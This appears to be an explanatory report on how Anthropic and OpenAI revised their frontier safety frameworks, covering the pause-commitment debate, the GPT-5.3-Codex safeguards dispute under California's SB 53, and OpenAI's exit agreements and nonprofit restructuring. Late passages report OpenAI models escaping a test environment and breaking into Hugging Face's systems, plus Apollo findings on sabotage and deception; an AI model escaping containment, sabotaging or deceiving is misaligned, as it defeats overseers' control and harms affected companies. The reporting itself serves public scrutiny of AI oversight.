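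Williams and Freund see more value in a pause, which they think would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and could have prompted action on the collective problem. They don't expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable while justifying the model's release. Neither side pointed to a company that had paused alone, so both were predicting how governments and competitors would react. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might be right one day, but he objects to promising one in advance, particularly one that would start when a company first believes its systems are dangerous.

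The argument also assumes that Anthropic would remain careful if it kept up with the other developers. One commenter beneath Karnofsky's post objected that a company's caution may not last, and that it no longer makes sense to call a developer cautious if it starts moving as fast as an incautious one.

Anthropic's evidence that the old requirements were unworkable is mixed. Its announcement quoted RAND's judgement that the highest security level, SL5, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic moved SL4 to the industry list, and Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the old ASL-4 security standard. RAND's statement about SL5 doesn't establish that SL4 was unachievable. Karnofsky's argument is more relevant. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers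 by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so much that it amounted to a pause.

Habryka agreed that the security goals were unachievable. He complained that he had told Anthropic's staff so for years, and that they had replied that the company was on track and would pause if it failed. Karnofsky's post partly supports this complaint. Karnofsky admits that when he promoted these policies, he already thought security against state attackers was unachievable if powerful AI came very soon. He supported the goal anyway, as something to work towards, and expected companies to "figure something out" if regulation never arrived.

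### Thresholds that a company would rather not cross

The other reason comes mostly from Karnofsky. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause if it declared that a model had crossed the CBRN-4 weapons threshold or AI R&D-5, the higher of the two research thresholds. He thought such a declaration could greatly damage the company and do little good for the public. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the capabilities or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions, but he said he had felt the pressure.

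Deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold left a lot of room for judgement. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, the lower research threshold. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The decision made little practical difference, because crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment, and it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. At the next threshold, a similarly subjective judgement could have stopped the company's work.

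A commenter who posts as aysja drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that a company shouldn't govern itself if the prospect of a pause tempts it to understate its risks. Aysja added that Anthropic had removed this temptation by dropping its commitment to pause, which left it free to release a model it knew to be dangerous. Karnofsky replied that he had been describing psychological pressure, like people's reluctance to admit they were wrong, and not instructions from executives. He did not think such feelings implied a failure of governance. This only partly answers the objection, because a bias can distort a risk assessment without anyone ordering it.

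Outside review would be a more direct remedy. Version 3.0 requires it only in certain circumstances, and Karnofsky conceded that the capability threshold for requiring it should ideally be somewhat lower. He said the drafters had not refined the threshold partly because they ran out of time. Suitable reviewers were also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. He said an external review of the first Risk Report was already under way, although the policy did not yet require one.

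### What Anthropic's staff had told people

The angriest part of the discussion was about what Anthropic had led people to believe. Karnofsky had tried to address this in advance in his post. He wrote that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

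Habryka thought this understated what had happened. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. This usually came up when he asked about an apparent promise not to advance the state of AI capabilities. The employees would tell him that this had never been a clear promise, but that the RSP was an explicit one and he should hold Anthropic to it. He made an exception for Karnofsky, whose statements he had found reasonable and consistent.

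As an on-the-record example, he cited an older conversation with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had defended the company over ASL-4. Someone doubted that the policy committed Anthropic to anything definite, and Hubinger insisted that it stated clearly when the company would pause. Hubinger's colleague Hatfield-Dodds marked his agreement.

Hubinger replied that Habryka had misread him. He said he had been answering the claim that the policy did not specify the conditions for a pause, and it did specify them. Nobody had asked him whether Anthropic might later change those conditions. He added that people should now put less weight on the original case for such policies, because it had depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he thought had become extremely unlikely. Version 3.0 relied on transparency instead.

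Habryka answered with a hypothetical about his own site, LessWrong. A user worries that the site will share private messages, and he tells them that the privacy policy clearly forbids it. A week later he changes the policy, shares the messages and explains that he was only describing the old policy. He also noted that the original question was about what Anthropic would "actually" commit to, and that a prediction market he and Hubinger had set up made no exception for changes to the policy.

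Hubinger may well have been right on the narrow question of where the current text draws the line. But someone who asks whether a company will really stop wants to know more than that, and a confident answer about the text could easily mislead them. Williams and Freund, who are not part of the dispute, also say that Anthropic gave the impression it had made a binding promise and failed to correct it.

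### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Aysja argued that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards over time, but not to remove the if-then structure altogether. In Aysja's view, removing it broke an important promise, because people had relied on that promise and made career decisions based on it.

Karnofsky disagreed. He had worked on other projects that became almost unrecognisable, and he would never have agreed that a completely new kind of policy would change only in its details. He guessed there was some truth to the claim that people had relied on the promise. But he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it, and the only quotation he kept seeing was Hubinger's, which Hubinger disputed. Another commenter objected that a project turning out differently is not the same as a company walking back a safety commitment, and Karnofsky did not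 reply.

Karnofsky's account of his own expectations was better supported. In the post he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been one of his core goals for these policies. He said he had wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the risks. When a reader cited one of his earlier reports as evidence that he had changed his mind, he replied that his writing had always described the benefits as coming through government policy and had generally discussed escape clauses. Another reader found a passage in the same report saying that a commitment could lapse if a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model.

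Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, more than a year after it published the first policy. So although he has been consistent, what he hoped for in 2023 is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders meant by a "public commitment", or of what their employees told outsiders.

### Questions without an answer

One commenter argued that everybody had known a pause would look unattractive in the middle of a race, and that the promise to pause was supposed to stop the race from getting that far. He compared it to nuclear deterrence, where the threat to retaliate works only if the other side believes it, even though retaliating helps nobody once the missiles are in the air. Nobody at Anthropic replied directly. Karnofsky had written in the post that some companies close to the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, so a promise to pause would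 not have deterred them. He chose not to name those companies, which makes the claim hard to check.

Karnofsky had also said that no regulation came close to requiring companies to pause under certain conditions. A commenter pointed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Karnofsky didn't explain how the code differed from the kind of rule he thought was missing. The commenter noted that companies make this judgement using their own safety frameworks, so a company that loosens its framework may also loosen what the code requires of it.

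Several people asked why Anthropic was not speaking out more. One wrote that if incentives were forcing it to give up something that was good for human survival, it should be "screaming from the rooftops". He wanted Dario Amodei, the chief executive, to announce that a pause was possible and desirable, since political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public. Another was astonished that so few people had mentioned money, given that Amodei stood to become a billionaire and Karnofsky stood to benefit through his marriage. Karnofsky responded to neither, but he told aysja that he did not think a race was inevitable and that Anthropic might be able to make one less likely.

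Someone else asked whether Anthropic would carry on whatever the risks, and whether it would tell the public if the evidence got much worse. A person who said he had no particular decision-making power there replied that Anthropic might pause alone if it judged that to be a good idea, though it probably never would. He expected it to disclose bad news unless doing so would speed up competitors or help people misuse AI. If it did not, he said, "easily a dozen people" would resign and blow the whistle. His answer does not commit the company, though it may describe the staff fairly.

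### GovAI's change of mind

Williams and Freund, who were writing for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first. They worried mainly that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying it.

They compared three things Anthropic could have done. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise but relied on the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger even when they added a lot. They preferred the third option, which was to admit that it was not going to pause, explain why and offer something else. They also valued the new documents in their own right, especially because the Risk Reports can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. They knew of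 no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

They could accept the loss of the pause commitment partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. Someone who had believed the promise would see a larger loss.

They still had several objections. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have made more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's safety goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of models above a certain capability. They argued that if the underlying problem is collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for strong regulation. They also worried that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, might copy the weaker commitments without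 the new reports. In their view, whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and what the other companies do.

### Version 3.1 and the freedom to pause

Anthropic revised the policy again on 2 April, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect. In the new version, Anthropic stated that it remained free to take measures such as pausing development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", even where the RSP did not require them. Anthropic said that this had already been true under version 3.0 and that the update only made it clearer.

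Anthropic linked the change to criticism in a limited way. It wrote that "readers noted" two places where the language could be clearer, including this one, but it did not name the readers or mention the argument about a broken promise. It also said that neither edit significantly changed the substance.

That is accurate, but the edit gave the critics very little. They had complained that Anthropic was no longer obliged to pause, and Anthropic only confirmed that it was allowed to. It did not describe when it would do so. Karnofsky had mentioned a private document on when he thought a unilateral pause would be justified, and said he might make a version of it public. Habryka, who was otherwise mostly critical of the new policy, urged him to publish it.

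The other edit clarified the threshold for automated research, which version 3.0 had defined as the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one. That could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specifies the first meaning and gives an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain, so achieving that in one year would count as doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic's models would also meet the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

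In the same update, Anthropic reported that it had already achieved two of the Roadmap's goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. It replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects. This shows that the company was tracking its goals, but starting a project and writing a report are much easier than making model weights hard to steal. Whether public goals can motivate a company as strongly as the threat of a pause will only become clear when the company is about to miss a difficult goal.

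### "Pause now"

Some of the critics had never wanted conditional promises. Habryka argued that around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow it down directly and asking companies and governments to agree to slow down later if tests revealed certain dangers. Most of the effort went into the second plan. He took version 3.0 as proof that this plan had failed, and said that "If-then commitments are dead." He wanted people to switch to measures that would take effect immediately, such as making developers liable for harm, halting the construction of data centres or taxing AI chips.

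Karnofsky partly agreed. There had been far less political will to slow AI than he had hoped, and some of the RSP project's founding hopes now looked untenable. But he thought the lack of political will was "an even bigger update away from 'pause now' movements". Governments had shown some interest in rules based on testing and almost none in slowing AI immediately. If they would not accept a promise to stop later under specified conditions, they were even less likely to stop now.

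He also thought a global pause in 2023 would have been a mistake. Compared with a pause at the point the original RSP implied, he thought the world would have lost many chances to do useful alignment research and learn about AI, while preventing almost no additional catastrophic risk. He still saw merit in a worldwide pause at roughly the time the old policy called for one, but he no longer wanted Anthropic to commit to stopping alone.

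Habryka replied that he hadn't been defending a pause in 2023. He thought a short pause then would have been useful mainly because it would have made later pauses easier, and that the ideal point to stop was probably around the capabilities he expected AI to have in early 2027. He also disputed Karnofsky's reading of the politics, citing SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, and proposals in Congress for a moratorium on data centres. He said he had seen nothing comparable for if-then rules. Karnofsky answered that comparing the influence of two broad movements was much "muddier" than asking whether either could bring about a pause, and did not argue the point further.

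The record up to then partly supported each of them. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, while SB 53 and a similar New York law had passed, which supports Karnofsky's claim that testing and safeguards were easier to get into law. But a company can rewrite the framework that such laws require it to follow, as Anthropic had just done. A treaty campaigner in the same discussion thought there was no appetite for either kind of pause. Karnofsky was also judging the politics of February 2026, seven months before Amodei called for a slower pace.

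## OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework and the objections to it

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, ten months before Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. The new version was clearer in some places and weaker in others. In February 2026, one row of a table in the framework led to a claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53, the California law that requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

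OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented kind of danger, and OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

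### What OpenAI dropped and added

| Capability | Before April 2025 | From April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research |
| Autonomy | Tracked as one category | AI self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and self-replication moved to research |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |
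| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests) and undermining safeguards | Not a category | Research |

OpenAI measures the tracked capabilities before each major release and ties safeguards to the results. For the research categories, it mainly promises further study and lists possible responses. To be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would instead ban the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse.

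Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing high-risk ones with safeguards. This was probably a smaller retreat than it sounds, because a "high" rating doesn't mean the same thing in the two frameworks. OpenAI used to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. It now tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and judges the safeguards separately.

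### The competitor clause

The revision also let OpenAI respond to a less careful rival. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the changes, the company wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It can do so only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
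- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause in the framework is slightly broader than the announcement. It also covers a rival that has developed such a system but not released it, and it applies to Critical models as well as High ones. OpenAI also says in the framework that it will share information to show that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's.

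These conditions are stricter in one respect than Anthropic's escape clause of October 2024, which did not require Anthropic to keep stronger safeguards than its rival. But this requirement is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

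### Adler and the outside reviewers

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote on X. The framework largely supports his claim. According to a footnote, a fine-tuned version of a model below the High level will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to think its capabilities have increased significantly. "Quietly" is also fair, because OpenAI left this change off its list of twelve key changes. Adler was still "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated the framework, and pointed out that it wasn't strictly required to.

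More of the critics objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion could be an existential danger to individuals such as children, or to people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said it was a mistake to make this change while language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher who asked not to be named defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and harder to define than assistance with a weapon.

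Radsch's point about individuals does not really answer OpenAI's argument, since the framework covers only harm on an enormous scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, made a better objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He agreed that society would have to respond to persuasive AI, but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He quoted the old Critical threshold for persuasion, which described content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests. A model that could produce such content might well cause severe harm by OpenAI's own definition, even if no current model comes close.

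Two long-standing critics attacked the competitor clause. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, took the clause as a signal that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone". The article quoted the clause without its conditions. Those conditions partly address Marcus's objection, because OpenAI would break its own policy if it used the clause in secret, but OpenAI can also rewrite the policy.

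Zach Stein-Perlman, who had questioned Anthropic about its policy in 2024, called the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He liked its structure and its attention to the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But he thought it wasn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. He also pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

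Goldman and Kahn's article contained no response from OpenAI to any of its critics, and no later reply to Adler is known. The closest to a reply is a remark by Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's chief of preparedness, that automated testing had helped the company strike "a good balance". The Decoder explained that this remark concerned reports that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety reviews, so it was not a reply to objections about the new framework.

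### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. It was also the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's main cybersecurity tests. One test simulated attacks on computer networks, and the model completed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model was High and was treating it that way as a precaution. Sam Altman was less guarded on X, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

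For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework requires OpenAI to secure the model against theft and prevent customers from misusing it. For "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI must also guard against misalignment, the possibility that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A skilled hacking model might disable the systems meant to contain it. Safeguards could include a second AI system that blocks harmful actions, or a rule that a person must approve potentially harmful ones.

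OpenAI described its protections against misuse at length in the system card. On misalignment, it said it had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months. But the monitoring happened after a delay, so it could not prevent harm, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks".

OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. In a note in the system card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability. It promised to make the meaning more explicit in a future version of the framework.

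### Which reading fits the text

The words "in conjunction with" appear in the disputed row's risk column, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could escape its controls. The column listing the safeguards has no such condition. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the safeguards are presumably meant to address the risk described beside them.

Another part of the framework suggests that the cybersecurity requirement does not depend on autonomy. OpenAI's potential responses to long-range autonomy include requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any autonomous model that is High in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add very little to that rule, and OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to include it for cybersecurity alone.

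OpenAI could also have accepted the requirement and tried to meet it. The framework allows OpenAI to argue that a model is safe from misalignment because it cannot act autonomously, and names tests of long-range autonomy as the evidence. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests of this kind and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line. OpenAI's reading of the framework therefore exempted a model for lacking an ability that OpenAI could not measure well.

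The other evidence on autonomy was mixed. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. But OpenAI wrote that its own attack simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it, though it rarely deceived anyone unprompted. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, and OpenAI's case for the exemption was largely an argument of that kind.

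### The claim under SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the claim in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* on 10 February, five days after the model's release. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed.

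An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The spokesperson said the model had not shown long-range autonomy, based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote on X that OpenAI appeared to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". Adler and Mowshowitz did not find the wording ambiguous either, Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents The Midas Project's side of the dispute.

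No penalty or ruling on the claim had become public by early October 2026, so no authority is known to have decided which reading is right. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny that an investigation existed. The financial stakes for OpenAI were small, since Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and the company's value at $730 billion.

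On 28 May, OpenAI separated its legal duties from the disputed document by publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as its framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law required. According to Gallagher, Anthropic had already published a separate and much thinner compliance document shortly before SB 53 took effect. A company that does this can break a promise in its more detailed policy without necessarily breaking the law. The Midas Project's claim may have given OpenAI a reason to make the change, but OpenAI attributed the new document to emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union.

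### The dispute returns in July

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reportedly operated on their own for days. OpenAI had said in February that the safeguards were unnecessary without long-range autonomy. Johnston, quoted in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), said these models clearly had such autonomy and asked, "so where are the safeguards now?"

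Calvin and Johnston also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston acknowledged that this could be disputed. One version of the threshold requires a model to find unknown security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the Critical level. A spokesperson called the incident "unprecedented" and promised a technical report after a review.

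The break-in drew official pressure, which the February claim had not. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI over the incident, not over the framework's wording. In August, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). No new version is known to have appeared by early October, eight months after OpenAI promised to clarify the clause.

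### How the replies compare with Anthropic's

Both companies defended themselves by saying what they had meant by a disputed passage. Anthropic employees did much of this under their own names on a public forum, where critics could question them and sometimes got them to concede a point. OpenAI's unnamed spokespeople replied through a reporter. No OpenAI employee is known to have debated the clause with the critics in public.

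The note in the system card was more informative than either statement from a spokesperson, and OpenAI published it before The Midas Project made its claim. In it, OpenAI pointed readers to the problem and admitted that the monitoring fell short of the standard. OpenAI would have left the note out if it had wanted to hide the gap. But the note did not change the framework or OpenAI's safeguards.

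Anthropic was more careful than OpenAI about timing. Before it released Claude Opus 4, it withdrew the promise that critics accused it of breaking. OpenAI could have amended its framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which Johnston's own account of SB 53 suggests would have been legal. Critics would then have accused it of weakening its policy, as they had accused Anthropic, but would have had much less reason to accuse it of breaking the law.

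## OpenAI gives ground on exit agreements and nonprofit control

OpenAI had conceded more in two disputes before the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. In May 2024 the company released former employees from a promise never to criticise it, and a year later it abandoned a plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of the business. Leaked contracts helped the critics in the first dispute, and in the second, two state attorneys general had the power to object to the plan.

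### The exit agreements

In May 2024 several prominent researchers left OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and outsiders wondered why former employees said so little about the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on 17 May that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*).

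OpenAI enforced this through equity. Employees held units in the business that vested over time, and they would normally expect to keep vested units after leaving. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing units that could be worth millions of dollars. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days. Employees who signed received nothing beyond the equity they had already earned.

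Sam Altman soon apologised. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he "did not know this was happening" and should have, according to Gizmodo. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote, according to Vox's reporting, quoted by the blogger Hasnain.

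On 22 May Vox published documents that made these accounts harder to believe. One was a letter, signed by Kwon, telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. The founding documents of the holding company for employees' equity gave it almost unlimited power to take equity back. Altman had signed some of the documents Vox obtained. Executives sometimes sign documents they haven't read closely, so this doesn't prove that he lied, but the threat was evidently part of OpenAI's standard paperwork. His other claim, that OpenAI had never carried out the threat, may well be true, since the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out.

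According to Best of AI's summary of Vox's article, OpenAI then said it was contacting former employees to assure them their equity was safe and to release them from the non-disparagement terms. This was a change of conduct because the company gave up a right it could have enforced.

The leaks explain OpenAI's concession better than its own discovery of the provision about a month earlier. Kwon's message suggests that OpenAI might have fixed the problem without the press, but the company isn't known to have released anyone during that month. The effect of the leaks is hard to separate from that of anger among OpenAI's own employees, who also held equity and could expect the same paperwork when they left. The critics' arguments probably mattered less, because Altman never defended the clause. King's research on boycotts would also predict a quick concession, since OpenAI already looked bad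 after the departures. If OpenAI had really never used the clause, it also gave up little by dropping it.

The release may have made later criticism easier. Ten former employees, nine of whom had left after the company introduced the provision, signed an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring in April 2025. The letter cited the exit agreements as one reason not to trust OpenAI.

### The nonprofit and the plan to end its control

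OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary with several restrictions:

- The nonprofit's board had full control over the subsidiary's management.
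- The subsidiary's duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit.
- Investors could earn only a capped return, at first up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit owned everything above the cap.
- AGI, if OpenAI built it, would belong to the nonprofit.

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

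A charity controlled OpenAI, which gave state attorneys general power over the company because they supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means everyone.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced plans to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The new company would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said it needed far more capital than it had imagined, and that investors wanted ordinary shares and a more conventional structure.

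### Two different demands

Former employees objected almost immediately. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, saw "red flags" and worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the company too much freedom to become a normal business, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024) reports.

The most detailed objection was an open letter of 17 April 2025 from Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign by former employees, lawyers and advocates. The signatories, who included three Nobel laureates and staff of Encode, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring and preserve the existing safeguards. They also wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, and any director who had undermined the integrity of its decision to be removed.

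The signatories started from OpenAI's legal purpose, which is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. They argued that a plan that helped OpenAI compete did not necessarily serve that purpose, and that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control because it couldn't buy comparable influence over AGI elsewhere. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

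They also pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why simplifying its capital structure, as investors wanted, required an end to nonprofit control. The unfamiliar part of that structure was the profit caps. OpenAI had said that its board could not directly consider investors' interests, but according to the letter, the board could already do so whenever this served the mission.

Eight days earlier, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had also petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the plan. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) records that they asked him to value the charity's assets and distribute them to organisations "fully independent of OpenAI". The former employees wanted the charity to keep control of OpenAI, so no outcome could have fully satisfied both groups.

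In a brief public reply to the open letter, OpenAI told the Associated Press that any changes would be "in service of ensuring the broader public can benefit from AI", according to Briefly's *Ex-OpenAI workers ask state AGs to block for-profit conversion*.

### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May, eighteen days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit arm and own a large share of it. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation. Bret Taylor, the chairman, said the board had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). In the same announcement, Altman said OpenAI would abolish the profit caps.

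Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition. They told Bonta that it contained "serious misconceptions", and that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI no longer proposed this, but when the petitioners wrote, its published plan was for the new company to run the business while the nonprofit did charitable work. The lawyers also blamed Elon Musk and other "powerful detractors" for spreading a false narrative. OpenAI had credited civic leaders with influencing its decision, and it was now telling the regulator that a group of them had misunderstood it. Taylor did not say whether the leaders he credited were the petitioners, the commission of nonprofit leaders that OpenAI had recently appointed, or somebody else.

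Pressure from the attorneys general is the most likely cause of the reversal. Delaware's Kathleen Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the open letter, in response to news of the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and OpenAI's account agrees on this point. The board also had reason to fear a legal challenge. In Wiblin and Chan Loui's *Emergency pod* (2025), recorded two months before the reversal, Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law, discussed a ruling in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in which the judge refused to block the restructuring before trial but brought the trial forward. The podcast's summary warned that if the directors went ahead, they could face a lawsuit for a gross breach of their duty to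 the public.

Two other considerations made the concession easier. Altman said the compromise satisfied investors enough for them to keep funding the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. Nonprofit control could also protect OpenAI's leaders from a takeover. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit in February 2025, and the Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend him off.

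The open letter may still have helped. OpenAI had previously presented ending nonprofit control as part of making itself attractive to investors. In May it simplified its capital structure while keeping that control, which the letter had implied was possible. But it simplified the structure by removing the profit caps, which the signatories also wanted to keep. The attorneys general had been negotiating for months and could have reached the same compromise without the letter.

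### What the attorneys general obtained

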